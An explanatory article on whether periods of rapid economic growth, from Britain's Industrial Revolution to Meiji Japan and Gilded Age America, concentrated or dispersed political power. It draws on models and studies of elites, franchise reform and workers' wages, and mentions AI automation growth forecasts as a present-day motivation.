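# Did periods of rapid economic growth concentrate or disperse political power?

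## What counts as rapid growth, and as political power

Economic growth is a lasting rise in what a society produces. Political power is, roughly, the ability to make decisions that other people have to live with. For most of history, output grew too slowly to notice within a lifetime. From about 1760 it sped up, first in Britain and then across much of Europe, North America and Asia. Over the same two and a half centuries, manufacturers joined landowners in government, most adults in many countries won the vote, and a few industrial states conquered large parts of the world. Scholars still disagree about how far growth caused these political changes and whether it concentrated or dispersed power.

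The argument dates back almost to the first factories. The British historian and politician Thomas Macaulay declared in 1842 that universal suffrage was incompatible with property and civilization, as the political scientist Carles Boix recounts in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023). Karl Marx made much the same prediction a few years later, though he welcomed the outcome Macaulay feared. A century later, the sociologist Daniel Bell described a rough consensus among Western intellectuals in favour of political pluralism, a mixed economy and the welfare state. The subject has drawn new interest because some forecasters expect artificial intelligence to take over most human work and raise growth to several times its present rate.

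### Growth regimes

A growth regime is a long period in which economic output grows by a roughly steady percentage each year. That percentage jumps from one regime to the next. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) combined estimates of world output over two million years and found that three regimes (hunting, farming and industry) described them reasonably well.

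Economies grew slowly in the farming era. The OECD's *The World Economy* summarizes estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that average world income per head rose by only about 50% between the year 1000 and 1820, while population rose fourfold. Total output therefore grew by about 0.2% a year, and output per head by 0.05%. Output per head grew faster in England, at 0.18% a year from the 1270s to 1700, while total output grew at 0.22%, according to Stephen Broadberry (2022) in *British Economic Growth and Development*.

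| Period | Growth of total output, % a year | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Farming era (England, 1270s to 1700) | 0.2 | about 315 |
| Britain, 1770 to 1860 | 1.2, rising to 2.3 | 58, falling to 30 |
| United States and Western Europe after 1900 | 2.5 to 3 | 28 to 23 |
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1960s to 1980s | roughly 8 to 10 | 9 to 7 |
| Projections for full automation | 18 to 30 | about 4 to under 3 |

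The figures in the British row come from Nicholas Crafts's *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), and those for the West after 1900 come from Boix. The East Asian figures are round numbers. The East Asian countries could grow faster than any in the earlier rows partly through technological diffusion, by adopting techniques that the leaders had already paid to invent.

The last row is a disputed forecast. Full automation here means that machines can do nearly all the work people do, at lower cost. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects the projections. In the baseline scenario of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation takes twenty years, by which time growth reaches 18% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests growth of 30% or more a year by the end of this decade. The paper also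 includes scenarios with far less growth, in which AI adds 7% to output over ten years, or as little as 1.25%.

Britain's industrial growth looks modest beside the later rows, and growth per head was slower still. Broadberry finds that British income per head grew by 0.74% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, slightly less than the 0.76% in the decades after the Black Death. After the plague, total output fell, but the population fell faster, and each survivor had more land to work. In the nineteenth century, income per head rose while the population grew by 1.3% a year, a combination no earlier economy had sustained for long.

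*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that English productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860. It infers productivity from wages and population back to 1250. Plague roughly halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not improved, because the same number of workers on the same land would otherwise have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which points to growing productivity.

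Five per cent a decade is far too little to explain output growth of around 2% a year. Much of the rest came from a change in what production required. Bouscasse and colleagues write output as

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

where A is productivity, Z land, K capital and L labour. The exponent α measures how much output depends on land, which is fixed in quantity. They estimate that α was 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution and had dropped to 0.29 by 1860. With the older value, a country that doubled both its workers and its capital got only about 38% more output, because everybody crowded onto the same fields. With the value for 1860 it got about 64% more. Coal made the difference. Firewood, draught animals and human muscle all need land to grow fuel or food, and coal hardly does. In 1700 coal supplied half the energy used in England and Wales; by 1850 it supplied 92%. For politics the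 detail matters because land was what the incumbent elite, the group that held wealth and office before growth sped up, mostly owned.

### Growth rate and income level

A country can have a high growth rate, which is how fast its output is rising, and a low income level, which is how rich it already is, or the reverse. A poor country with an income of $2,000 a head that grows at 8% a year doubles its income to $4,000 in nine years. In a rich country with $50,000 a head that grows at 2% a year, income rises by less than a fifth over the same period, but that is almost $10,000 a head. At these rates, the poor country would need about 56 years in total to catch up.

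*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the case for very fast growth, considers an objection that depends on the same distinction. If AI never supplied more than nine times the human input on each task, even full automation could raise world output no more than about tenfold. Growth would run at 26% a year if that happened over ten years, but at 2.3%, the pace of Britain in the 1850s, if it took a century. People would end up equally rich either way, but the faster growth would take only a decade to overturn occupations, fortunes and tax bases that would otherwise have three or four generations to adjust.

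Rapid growth and being rich may well affect politics differently, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Rapid growth can change who owns what before institutions respond, while in a rich country most people may have schooling, savings and something to lose.

### Four sources of power

The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, a history whose second volume runs from 1760 to 1914, distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power. The University of Sussex's *6 Sources of power*, a set of teaching notes, condenses the definitions. Ideological power grows out of people's need for meaning, and those who organize knowledge and belief hold it: churches, for instance. Economic power grows out of the need for subsistence and goes with control over how people produce and distribute goods. Military power is the mobilization of violence.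 Political power, in Mann's sense, is the regulation of a territory from a centre, which in practice means the state. (Mann also separates a state's reach into society from its rulers' freedom to act without consent, a distinction that matters for taxation and policing.)

Mann describes the four as "overlapping and intersecting" networks. G. William Domhoff, a sociologist who studies American elites, considers Mann's theory the best suited to research on power structures, and stresses that the relative weight of the networks changes over time. The example of a Manchester cotton master in 1830 shows why it helps to distinguish them. He might employ hundreds of people and be richer than many country gentlemen, yet his town had no member of parliament. Industrial growth had given him economic power but not yet political power, and nothing guaranteed that he would gain it.

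### Three questions about power

Whether growth concentrated or dispersed power depends on whether power means who belongs to the elite, how far rulers must heed the people they rule, or how power is divided between countries. Power can disperse in one of these senses while it concentrates in another. In 1832 Parliament widened the elite by giving Manchester its first seats in the modern era and the vote to many middle-class householders, but most of the men who worked in the mills still had no vote. In 1884 Parliament extended the vote to many rural working men, and that same winter European governments met in Berlin to agree rules for dividing up Africa.

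Researchers usually measure the make-up of the elite by counting how many members of parliament lived off land, how many came from trade and industry, and how many had worked for wages. This measure does not capture influence that people exercise from outside parliament.

How far rulers respond to the people they rule is harder to measure, and historians use several indicators at once. One is the franchise, meaning the legal right to vote and the share of adults who hold it, though it is an imperfect measure. The historian Martin Spychal (2026) calculates in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* that at most one adult man in six was on the register across the United Kingdom at the 1847 election, with about one in five in England and one in thirteen in Ireland. Most voting qualifications depended on property, so the same rule let in different numbers of people in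 different places. Men who qualified by occupying a house worth £10 a year in rent made up at most 9% of adult men in Stoke, and 25% in the London borough of Lambeth. Some men could vote in several constituencies, which inflates the totals. The 1832 act also enfranchised a class of tenants who, according to Modern History Review, typically voted as their landlords instructed.

A second measure is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. It is a rough guide to bargaining power, or what a group can win by threatening to withhold something others need. For industrializing Britain, the series Crafts compares range from 44% to 65% for 1860, so whether workers appear to have gained or lost ground depends on which series a historian uses.

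Tax revenue, the third measure, shows how much a government can extract, but not whether rulers bargained for the money or simply took it.

The measures for comparing countries are their shares of world output and territory. Maddison acknowledges in *The World Economy* (2003) that his figures for Africa have a weaker statistical basis than the others, and that for the centuries before 1820 the evidence is fuller for population than for income. Territory is easier to measure, but a claim on a map does not show how much control the claimant actually had.

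### Britain's dates

Britain industrialized first and has long records, so it is the natural place to set growth and votes side by side.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1600 | English productivity begins to grow |
| 1688 | The Glorious Revolution obliges the Crown to share power with Parliament |
| 1769 | Richard Arkwright patents the water frame, a spinning machine, and James Watt an improved steam engine |
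| 1810s | Productivity growth rises to about 5% a decade |
| 1832 | First Reform Act: the electorate of England and Wales grows from 366,000 to 650,000, about 18% of adult men |
| After 1830 | Steam power begins to add noticeably to productivity |
| 1842, 1848 | The Chartists, a mass movement for votes for all men, present their second and third petitions |
| After 1850 | Wages rise in line with output per worker |
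| 1867 | Second Reform Act: urban working men who meet a property qualification can vote |
| 1872 | Ballot Act: voting becomes secret |
| 1884 | Third Reform Act: voting rights in the counties move closer to those in the towns |
| 1918 | All men over 21 and most women over 30 can vote |
| 1928 | Women can vote at 21, as men do |

The later voting dates come from UK Parliament. The dates for steam and wages come from Niall Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), which draws on Crafts and the economic historian Robert Allen.

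By Crafts's growth rates, British output more than doubled between 1770 and 1830. Parliament had not yet passed any of the Reform Acts, so a historian who stops in 1830 sees sixty years of growth and hardly any change in who could vote. By 1860 output was about four and a half times its 1770 level, but the great majority of men still had no vote. Spychal's figures for 1847 imply that only about four in a hundred people, counting women and children, had one. A historian who stops in 1918, almost a century and a half after Arkwright's patent, sees a much larger electorate. The register that December held 21.4 million electors, 8.5 million of them women, according to *Electoral Register Timescales*.

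The starting date matters as much. The settlement of 1688 might have helped to cause growth that began around 1770, but it could be one of the results of growth that began around 1600, the date Bouscasse and colleagues estimate. They are fairly confident of the earlier date but not certain. Their simplest model gives a 73% probability that growth began before 1680, and a 60% probability that it began before 1640, shortly before the English Civil War.

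Britain's interval between industrializing and giving all men the vote does not generalize to other countries. France and Switzerland extended the vote to all men in 1848, seventy years before Britain, which had industrialized first.

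## What happened to landed elites when industry grew

As coal made output depend less on land, landowners in government had reason to be wary of industry. It created fortunes they did not control and filled towns with people who were not their tenants. Yet the landowners who governed Britain let industry grow, and those who governed Prussia did the same after about 1850. The Russian and Austrian courts resisted it for decades, although a richer country would have brought them more tax revenue.

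### Why a ruler might refuse growth

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain the difference with a model of a ruler who fears replacement. The ruler stands for the whole incumbent elite. The citizens produce an output A in each period, and the ruler taxes away a fixed share of it. A new technology, which costs nothing to adopt, would raise output to αA, where α is greater than 1. Each period runs in the same order:

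1. The ruler adopts the technology or blocks it.
2. Everyone learns how costly it would be to replace him this time, which varies by chance.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him. A newcomer always adopts the technology, because he has already secured power for that period.
4. Whoever now rules collects the tax.

The average cost of replacing a ruler is μ, the incumbency advantage, if he has adopted the technology, and γμ if he has blocked it, where γ is at least 1. A high γ means that new technology would destroy much of the ruler's advantage, perhaps by enriching his rivals or by moving unrest to new places, so that he no longer knows where to post his soldiers.

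Citizens who already have the new technology gain nothing more by changing rulers, so they remove an adopter only when his removal has a negative cost, for instance because he is incompetent. His chance of survival is ½ + μ. Citizens whose ruler has blocked the technology would get it from his successor, so they will pay up to α − 1 to be rid of him, and his chance of survival is ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The ruler adopts when

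α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

where neither chance of survival can go below 0 or above 1. The left side is the larger tax revenue multiplied by the chance of being there to collect it. The right side is the old revenue multiplied by the chance of surviving as a blocker. Suppose that the technology raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and that γ is 2.5:

| Ruler's position | μ | Survival if he adopts | Value of adopting | Survival and value if he blocks | Choice |
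|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to competition | 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| Partly secure | 0.2 | 70% | 0.77 | 0.90 | Blocks |
| Entrenched | 0.5 | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

The exposed ruler has little advantage to lose, and his subjects will probably remove him if he denies them the technology. The entrenched ruler will survive either way, so he allows it and collects more tax. The ruler in the middle would give up a good chance of survival for 10% more revenue, so he refuses. With these numbers, every ruler whose μ lies between about 0.11 and 0.41 blocks the technology. If it instead raised output by half, no ruler in this example would block it.

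The citizens could in principle promise the ruler a pension out of the extra output, but he would not believe them, because nothing would oblige them to pay once he had lost power. Economists call this a problem of credible commitment. People believe a promise only if breaking it would be difficult or would harm whoever made it.

Acemoglu and Robinson add that a ruler is more likely to block new technology if office also brings an income that does not grow with technology, such as rents from land worked by serfs, because the ruler then has more to lose. They argue that schooling makes blocking less likely, because educated workers make industry more productive and raise the tax it would yield. A foreign threat also favours adoption, since a country that falls behind its neighbours is easier to invade.

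In the model, a group's attitude to an invention should depend on whether it expects to keep political power, even if its land falls in value. A group that expected to keep power could allow the invention and tax those who gained from it. This differs from the older idea that interest groups resist inventions that would cost them money.

### Britain and Germany against Russia and Austria-Hungary

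Acemoglu and Robinson treat the British aristocracy as highly entrenched. The House of Lords protected landed interests until the Liberal governments after 1906, and the vote was extended gradually. British landowners also had less to lose than landowners elsewhere. Serfdom had long disappeared, many aristocrats held commercial investments, and the settlement of 1688 limited what anyone in government could extract. Landowners fought over the franchise and the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846, but did little to obstruct the factories.

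In the first half of the nineteenth century the Junkers, the landed nobility of eastern Prussia, opposed factories in their region because they expected factories to encourage socialism, and Prussian officials distrusted the railways. After the revolutions of 1848 the landowners gradually formed an alliance with industrialists, which historians call the coalition of iron and rye. The constitution of the German Empire gave Prussia 17 of the 58 votes in the federal council, enough for its conservative elite to block most national laws they opposed. From the late 1870s, tariffs protected the Junkers' grain.

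In Russia, Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, allowed a single railway line. His officials feared that factories would gather discontented workers in cities and that trains would help them travel. Defeat in the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 showed how far Russia had fallen behind, and Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs and promoted railways and industry. As the officials had feared, the new industrial cities were at the centre of the revolution of 1905. In Austria, the emperor Francis I refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", and the government began to promote industry only after 1848.

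The paper reproduces estimates of industrial output per head by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, in which Britain's level in 1900 equals 100:

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| United States | 9 | 21 | 126 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |

These numbers only partly fit the argument. In 1860 Germany was not far ahead of Austria-Hungary. Its large lead developed over the next fifty years, after the Austrian and Russian governments had stopped resisting industry. That resistance may explain why the two empires started late, but not why they then grew more slowly.

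Another difficulty is that nobody measured μ, so Acemoglu and Robinson infer how secure each elite felt from the history they are trying to explain. In their account the Junkers move from opposing industry to supporting it, but there is no independent evidence that they had crossed a threshold. They call these readings speculative. They do have direct evidence, from the words and decisions of the Russian and Austrian courts, that some rulers held back railways and factories because they feared revolution.

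### Merchants and kings in the Atlantic trade

Growing trade had already shifted power before there were factories. In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Acemoglu, Robinson and the economist Simon Johnson examined the period from 1500 to 1850. They found that Western Europe pulled ahead of Eastern Europe mainly because of the countries that traded across the Atlantic: Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain. They argue that profits from this trade, though too small relative to national income to explain much growth by themselves, mattered because of who received them.

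Growth from overseas trade dispersed political power in England and the Netherlands but concentrated it in Spain. English and Dutch rulers already faced some limits around 1500, and private merchants did most of the overseas trading. Trade enriched people outside the royal circle, who wanted secure property and could pay for armies to defend it. Many of them backed Parliament in the English Civil War and William of Orange in 1688. In Spain and Portugal, the Crown controlled trade through monopolies and licences, so American silver strengthened the king. France fell between these two cases.

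To test this, the study scored how tightly each country's institutions constrained its ruler, and found that Atlantic trade was associated with more growth and further limits on rulers where the early scores were higher. But the evidence rests on only five Atlantic traders, and the early scores are the researchers' own judgements about monarchies of five centuries ago. Trade also cannot fully explain limits on kings, since by this account some limits had to exist already.

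### How long British landowners stayed rich

The historian W. D. Rubinstein studied probates, the official valuations of what people left when they died, and concluded that the greatest landowners were richer than the richest businessmen until 1914, if not later. Manufacturers therefore took well over a century of industrial growth to overtake them. If landowners' political position depended on their wealth, we would not expect industrial growth to have weakened it early.

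Industrial growth helped landed elites keep their position. The clearest example in Rubinstein's *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century* is the Grosvenor family. Its nearly worthless fields in west London became Mayfair and Pimlico. The head of the family, the Duke of Westminster, was worth about £14 million when he died in 1899. Other peers owned coal seams, docks or land that railways needed. Primogeniture, the custom of leaving an estate whole to the eldest son, kept these fortunes together.

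At first, almost no newly rich manufacturers entered the aristocracy. Rubinstein counts some 400 to 500 new peerages, hereditary titles that carried a seat in the House of Lords, between 1780 and 1880. Apart from the most senior judges, no more than about 20 of the recipients had made their money in middle-class occupations. The first manufacturer to receive a peerage was Edward Strutt, a cotton master, in 1856. From the 1880s prime ministers gave businessmen many more peerages, and businessmen received almost half of those created between 1880 and 1945.

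Rubinstein argued that few businessmen had bought landed estates of any size. F. M. L. Thompson replied that Rubinstein had misused the probate records and overlooked buyers of smaller estates, of 1,000 to 3,000 acres. Most scholars now side with Thompson, according to Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*. Rubinstein also argued that a disproportionate share of wealthy businessmen were London merchants and financiers, but Nicholas (1999), in *Wealth Making in Nineteenth-and Early Twentieth-Century Britain*, found that big industrialists in the provinces made fortunes of similar size.

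Neither dispute settles whether dukes were richer than manufacturers, and the probate data used to compare them have a weakness. Scott (2021), in *The anatomy of Britain's inter-war super-rich*, points out that a businessman's income typically peaks in his fifties and that he may have spent or given away much of his fortune before he dies. Inherited fortunes belong to older people on average. Comparing wealth at death may therefore overstate how rich landowners were relative to businessmen, and make business wealth appear to overtake landed wealth later than it did.

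Scott avoided the problem by using a list of living millionaires that the tax authorities compiled for 1928/9. The dukes of Bedford and Westminster, the richest landowners on it, came seventh and eighth, with incomes of £360,000 and £336,000. The shipowner Sir John Ellerman, whose immigrant father left £600, had an income of £1,553,000. Scott's shorter account, *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'* (2020), puts the share of named millionaires with business fortunes at about 90%. Many had profited from cartels and mergers that held off competition, so new money did not always mean more open markets.

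Many landed families below the dukes stayed wealthy into the twentieth century. Rothery traced the probates of 250 landowners from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. The families' personal wealth held up when grain prices collapsed in the middle of that period because they had moved money into safer investments. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), a study of hereditary peers' probates, reaches a similar result and dates serious decline only from the Second World War, although the wealth of new business peers hid some earlier losses among the older families.

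Both studies leave out settled land, the family estates that legal agreements tied to the next heir. These estates were often most of what a great family owned, so a landowner who sold fields and kept the proceeds as shares could look richer in these records. Rothery suspects this is why probate values jumped among gentry who died between 1910 and 1919. By the usual estimate, about six million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921, mostly to the farmers already renting them, though some historians question the figure. Families who sold could stay rich, but they no longer had tenants.

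### Did votes for workers remove aristocrats from the Commons?

In 1880, thirteen years after the Second Reform Act gave the vote to many urban working men, 394 of the 652 members of the Commons still came from the nobility or gentry. The count comes from David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990), as summarized in a review in The New York Review of Books. The count alone doesn't show whether the Act mattered, since there might have been even more aristocrats without it.

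Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle (2014), in *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy*, tried to isolate the Act's effect. The Act enlarged the electorate suddenly, and by much more in some constituencies than in others. They used this sudden, uneven change to separate the effect of the new voters from lasting local traits that might also influence whom a place elected. They examined the backgrounds of members of parliament and the composition of the Cabinet, and found that the reform had no causal effect on the aristocracy's political role. This supports a claim the political theorist Harold Laski made in 1928.

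The new voters did not drive aristocrats out, but they did affect elections. Berlinski and Dewan (2011), in *The political consequences of franchise extension*, found that the same Act changed electoral competition and the selection of candidates.

Because this result comes from comparing constituencies, it cannot detect a change that happened everywhere at once, such as a national party deciding to recruit fewer landowners. The Act also left most farm workers, over whom landlords had the most influence, without a vote. Until 1872, electors voted in public, where an employer or landlord could watch them.

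A later reform did more damage. In 1885 Parliament abolished constituencies whose population fell below a threshold. Van Coppenolle (2024), in *Unbreakable legacies*, found that members whose seats were abolished did about as well as others at the next election, but fewer of their relatives later entered the Commons. A family's connections and personal following were local, so a father whose constituency was abolished had much less to pass on.

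### What finally broke landed power

Several changes weakened the landed elite within about fifty years. Cheap American wheat lowered farm rents from the 1870s. The reforms of 1884 and 1885 gave rural working men the vote and redrew the constituencies. In 1909 the Lords rejected a Liberal budget that included new taxes on land, and in 1911 the Parliament Act took away their power to veto most laws. The top rate of tax on estates at death rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 65% by 1941. By Cannadine's count, barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families between the wars.

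Landowners do not seem to have lost office because they had become poor, since their share of the Commons collapsed while many of them were still very rich. *Trajectories* attributes much of the political loss to the growth of new parties and the limits on the House of Lords, and both depended on a mass electorate. Economic growth contributed by creating the towns and organizations in which those parties recruited, but this took four or five generations.

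A compromise in 1999 let 92 hereditary peers keep seats in the House of Lords, an arrangement that lasted until an Act of 2026 abolished it, according to History Today. Conservative peers opposed the bill until the government offered 15 extra life peerages, according to Unlock Democracy's *Hereditary peers to go*. Life peers sit in the Lords but cannot pass on the title.

### Prussia's weighted vote

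Prussia gave almost all adult men a vote in 1849 but gave those votes unequal weight. Officials ranked taxpayers from highest to lowest tax paid and divided them into three classes, each of which paid a third of the tax. Each class chose a third of the electors, who chose the members of parliament. The system lasted until 1918.

In a district where 1,000 voters pay 300 in tax, one man might pay 100, nine others 100 between them, and the remaining 990 the last 100. Each group chooses a third of the electors, so the richest man's vote counts as much as those of all nine men in the middle class, or all 990 in the lowest. The ten richest men choose two thirds of the electors and can outvote the other 990 even if those 990 all agree.

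Historians long assumed that this system served the Junkers. In *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-class Franchise*, Becker and Hornung (2020) tested that assumption using all 329 roll-call votes, which recorded each member's choice, in the Prussian lower house from 1867 to 1903, a period of rapid industrialization. They used patterns of agreement between members to place each one on a scale from economically conservative to economically liberal, separate from disputes over religion. They also calculated how unequal voting power was in each constituency.

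Members from constituencies with more unequal votes took more liberal positions. Liberal here has its nineteenth-century German sense of favouring business interests, not necessarily wider voting rights. The link was strongest in regions with large-scale industry. Becker and Hornung suggest that industrialists wanted such policies for their own benefit, and that where a handful of men controlled most of the electors, as ten did in the example above, they could easily agree on a candidate.

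Landownership was most unequal in the rural east, where the Junkers lived, but maps by Becker and Hornung show that votes were often most unequal in urban and industrial places. A factory owner who paid very high taxes in a town of poorly paid workers gained enormous voting weight. Industrial towns might have preferred liberal members under any voting system, so the correlation does not prove that the weighting alone produced the policies. It does count against the view that the franchise served only landowners. Rapid growth moved power from one part of the elite to another, under rules that kept it away from workers.

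### Japan pays off its warriors

Japan's old elite lost its privileges far faster. The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, had governed since the early seventeenth century. Under them, great lords called daimyo controlled their own domains. Below the daimyo were the samurai, hereditary warriors who lived on stipends paid in rice and who, with their families, made up some 5% or 6% of the population. The regime restricted foreign trade, which Acemoglu and Robinson interpret as caution by rulers who wanted stability above all. The arrival of American warships in 1853 showed that Japan could not defend itself. In 1868 reformers, most of them samurai from the western domains, overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name.

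The new government removed the old order in stages. The daimyo gave up their domains between 1869 and 1871, and prefectures under appointed governors replaced them. Conscription in 1873 ended the samurai's monopoly on bearing arms. Stipends still consumed a large part of the state's revenue, so in 1876 the government converted them into bonds. It also banned most samurai from wearing swords in public that year. Poorer samurai received bonds worth more years of income, but many could not live on the interest. In 1877 Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of 1868, led a rebellion of discontented samurai in the south-west. The new conscript army defeated it within months.

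The bonds gave the old elite the compensation that rulers in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could not rely on receiving. The settlement favored the daimyo, who were few and dangerous. They received generous terms, followed by titles in a new peerage and seats in an upper house. Many ordinary samurai became officials, officers, policemen or teachers, but others fell into poverty.

Half a century of growth replaced one oligarchy with another, and power did not pass to the population at large. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Japanese state strengthened its bureaucracy as the country industrialized, and it left much of industry to a few rich families, the *zaibatsu*, who stayed close to the government. A constitution modeled on Prussia's gave the army wide powers.

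### American industrialists and the legislatures

The northern United States had no aristocracy to displace. In the 2002 version of their paper, Acemoglu and Robinson treat the country as their case of political competition, where politicians who obstructed growth would soon have lost office. The country's landed elite was in the south, where planters lost their slaves in 1865 and, for some years, much of their control over state governments.

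Landed elites recovered much of the political power they had lost. In *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish formal power, which comes from laws and votes, from informal power, which comes from money, organization or force. An elite that loses formal power can invest more in informal power. In the US South, landowners and their allies used violence to keep Black citizens from voting, and from about 1890 they added poll taxes and literacy tests, which also excluded many poor white men.

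Northern industrialists used money to gain political influence. In 1867 and 1868 Oakes Ames, a congressman with a stake in the company building the Union Pacific railroad, sold company shares to fellow members of Congress for well below their value, while the railroad depended on federal subsidies. Railroads gave free passes to legislators and judges. Because state legislatures chose United States senators, a rich man who wanted a seat needed to win over only a few dozen people. A Senate committee concluded in 1900 that the copper magnate William A. Clark owed his seat to bribes paid to Montana legislators. He resigned, but the next legislature elected him again.

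Farmers, small businesses and middle-class reformers pressed for rules against each of these practices, and between 1887 and 1913 they won many of them:

| Complaint | Response |
|---|---|
| Railroads charged some customers far more than others | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 |
| Large companies combined to suppress competition | Sherman Antitrust Act, 1890 |
| Party insiders picked the candidates | Statewide primary elections, from 1903 |
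| Corporations financed federal campaigns | Tillman Act, 1907 |
| Large fortunes paid little federal tax | Sixteenth Amendment, allowing an income tax, 1913 |
| Legislators sold seats in the Senate | Seventeenth Amendment, direct election of senators, 1913 |

Several of these laws were weak at first. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act did not apply to a company that controlled almost all American sugar refining, because manufacturing was not interstate commerce. The government did not break up Standard Oil, the largest of the trusts, until 1911. The Tillman Act created no body to enforce it.

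Voters reformed the Senate by getting around legislators who benefited from the old system. States could not change the federal constitution alone, but they could hold votes on Senate candidates and press their legislators to accept the winner. By 1912 as many as 29 states had adopted some version of this, and many senators who voted on the amendment for direct elections already owed their seats to a popular vote.

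## Workers' bargaining power during industrialization

American farmers and small businessmen could use their votes against the railroads and the trusts, but few British workers could vote before 1867, so what workers got from their employers depended mostly on their bargaining power. Britain's early industrial growth weakened that power by making many workers easier to replace, and wages did not keep pace with output for any sustained period until the second half of the nineteenth century. Economists disagree about how badly workers did before then and how much their own power contributed to the improvement.

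### The handloom weavers

The two main steps in making cotton cloth are spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early eighteenth century, spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795, they needed 300 hours with the latest machines, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

Some spinners lost their work, but plentiful cheap yarn created jobs for weavers, who worked at home on handlooms. Weaving was easy to learn and required little money to start, and many former spinners took it up. By some accounts, a weaver could earn 40 shillings in a four-day week during the best years, from about 1780 to 1800. Then factories began to mechanize weaving too.

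| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Handloom weaver's weekly pay, in old pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | hardly any | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 99 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 75 |

Handloom weavers earned twice as much as cotton factory workers in 1806 but a fifth less in 1820. Factory workers earned about 120 pence a week in both years. Adjusted for prices, weavers' wages more than halved over this period. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy with a week's income, and averaged the four. The average fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

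Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their own figures suggest that it cannot explain the whole fall. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and early models worked hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast, and by 1833 there were 100,000 of them. Much of the drop in pay therefore came before the machines were numerous or very productive. Part of the reason may be that anyone could become a weaver. The number of handloom weavers rose by almost a third between 1806 and 1820, even as their pay fell, and people scattered among thousands of cottages could not easily organize a strike. After 1820 the power loom removed any chance that their pay would recover.

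Few weavers could move into better work. Spinning already used machines, Lancashire had no other booming industry, and the cotton factories employed only 126,000 people in 1820. Many of those were women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Some weavers also refused factory work because they valued their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, described the move into the mill as a fall in status, from a man who set his own hours to a "hand". Factory owners in some districts agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local employer, so workers there could not threaten to leave for a rival nearby.

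### Why wages can fall behind output

An employer decides whether to hire by considering how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. It can fall even while average output per worker rises.

Suppose ten weavers with handlooms each make 10 yards of cloth a day. An eleventh weaver would add another 10 yards, so an employer would profit from hiring him at any wage below the price of 10 yards. The employer then buys power looms that make 120 yards a day with only four workers. Average output triples from 10 yards per worker to 30, but a fifth worker would have no loom to mind and might add only 3 yards by carrying yarn and sweeping up. Six former weavers are now looking for work, so the employer has little reason to offer the four loom minders much more than a newcomer would accept.

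In the production function that Bouscasse and colleagues use for a whole economy, an extra worker adds a fixed fraction of average output per worker, equal to labour's exponent, 1 − α − β. The wage therefore rises with average output as long as the exponents do not change. Automation lowers labour's exponent because machines take over some of the tasks. If output per worker rises by half while labour's exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.4, an extra worker adds as much as before (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5), and all the gain goes to the owners of capital and land.

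Acemoglu and Johnson describe two ways in which the demand for labour can recover. Automation may make a product so cheap that sales rise sharply, leading the industry, or another that uses its product, to hire more people. Mechanized spinning helped weavers in this way. Technology can also create new tasks. If the mill in the example hires a mechanic whose repairs add 15 yards a day, an extra worker is worth more than in the handloom era. Even then, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, workers may not receive the gain unless they can bargain for it.

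David Ricardo, the leading British economist of his day, came to a similar view late in life. His *Principles of Political Economy* of 1817 did not mention that machines could harm workers. That year another writer, John Barton, put the argument to him, and Ricardo rejected it. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor". Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his book and announced that his opinion had changed considerably. In a letter of 1821 he went further, writing that if machines could do all the work that people did, nobody would need workers.

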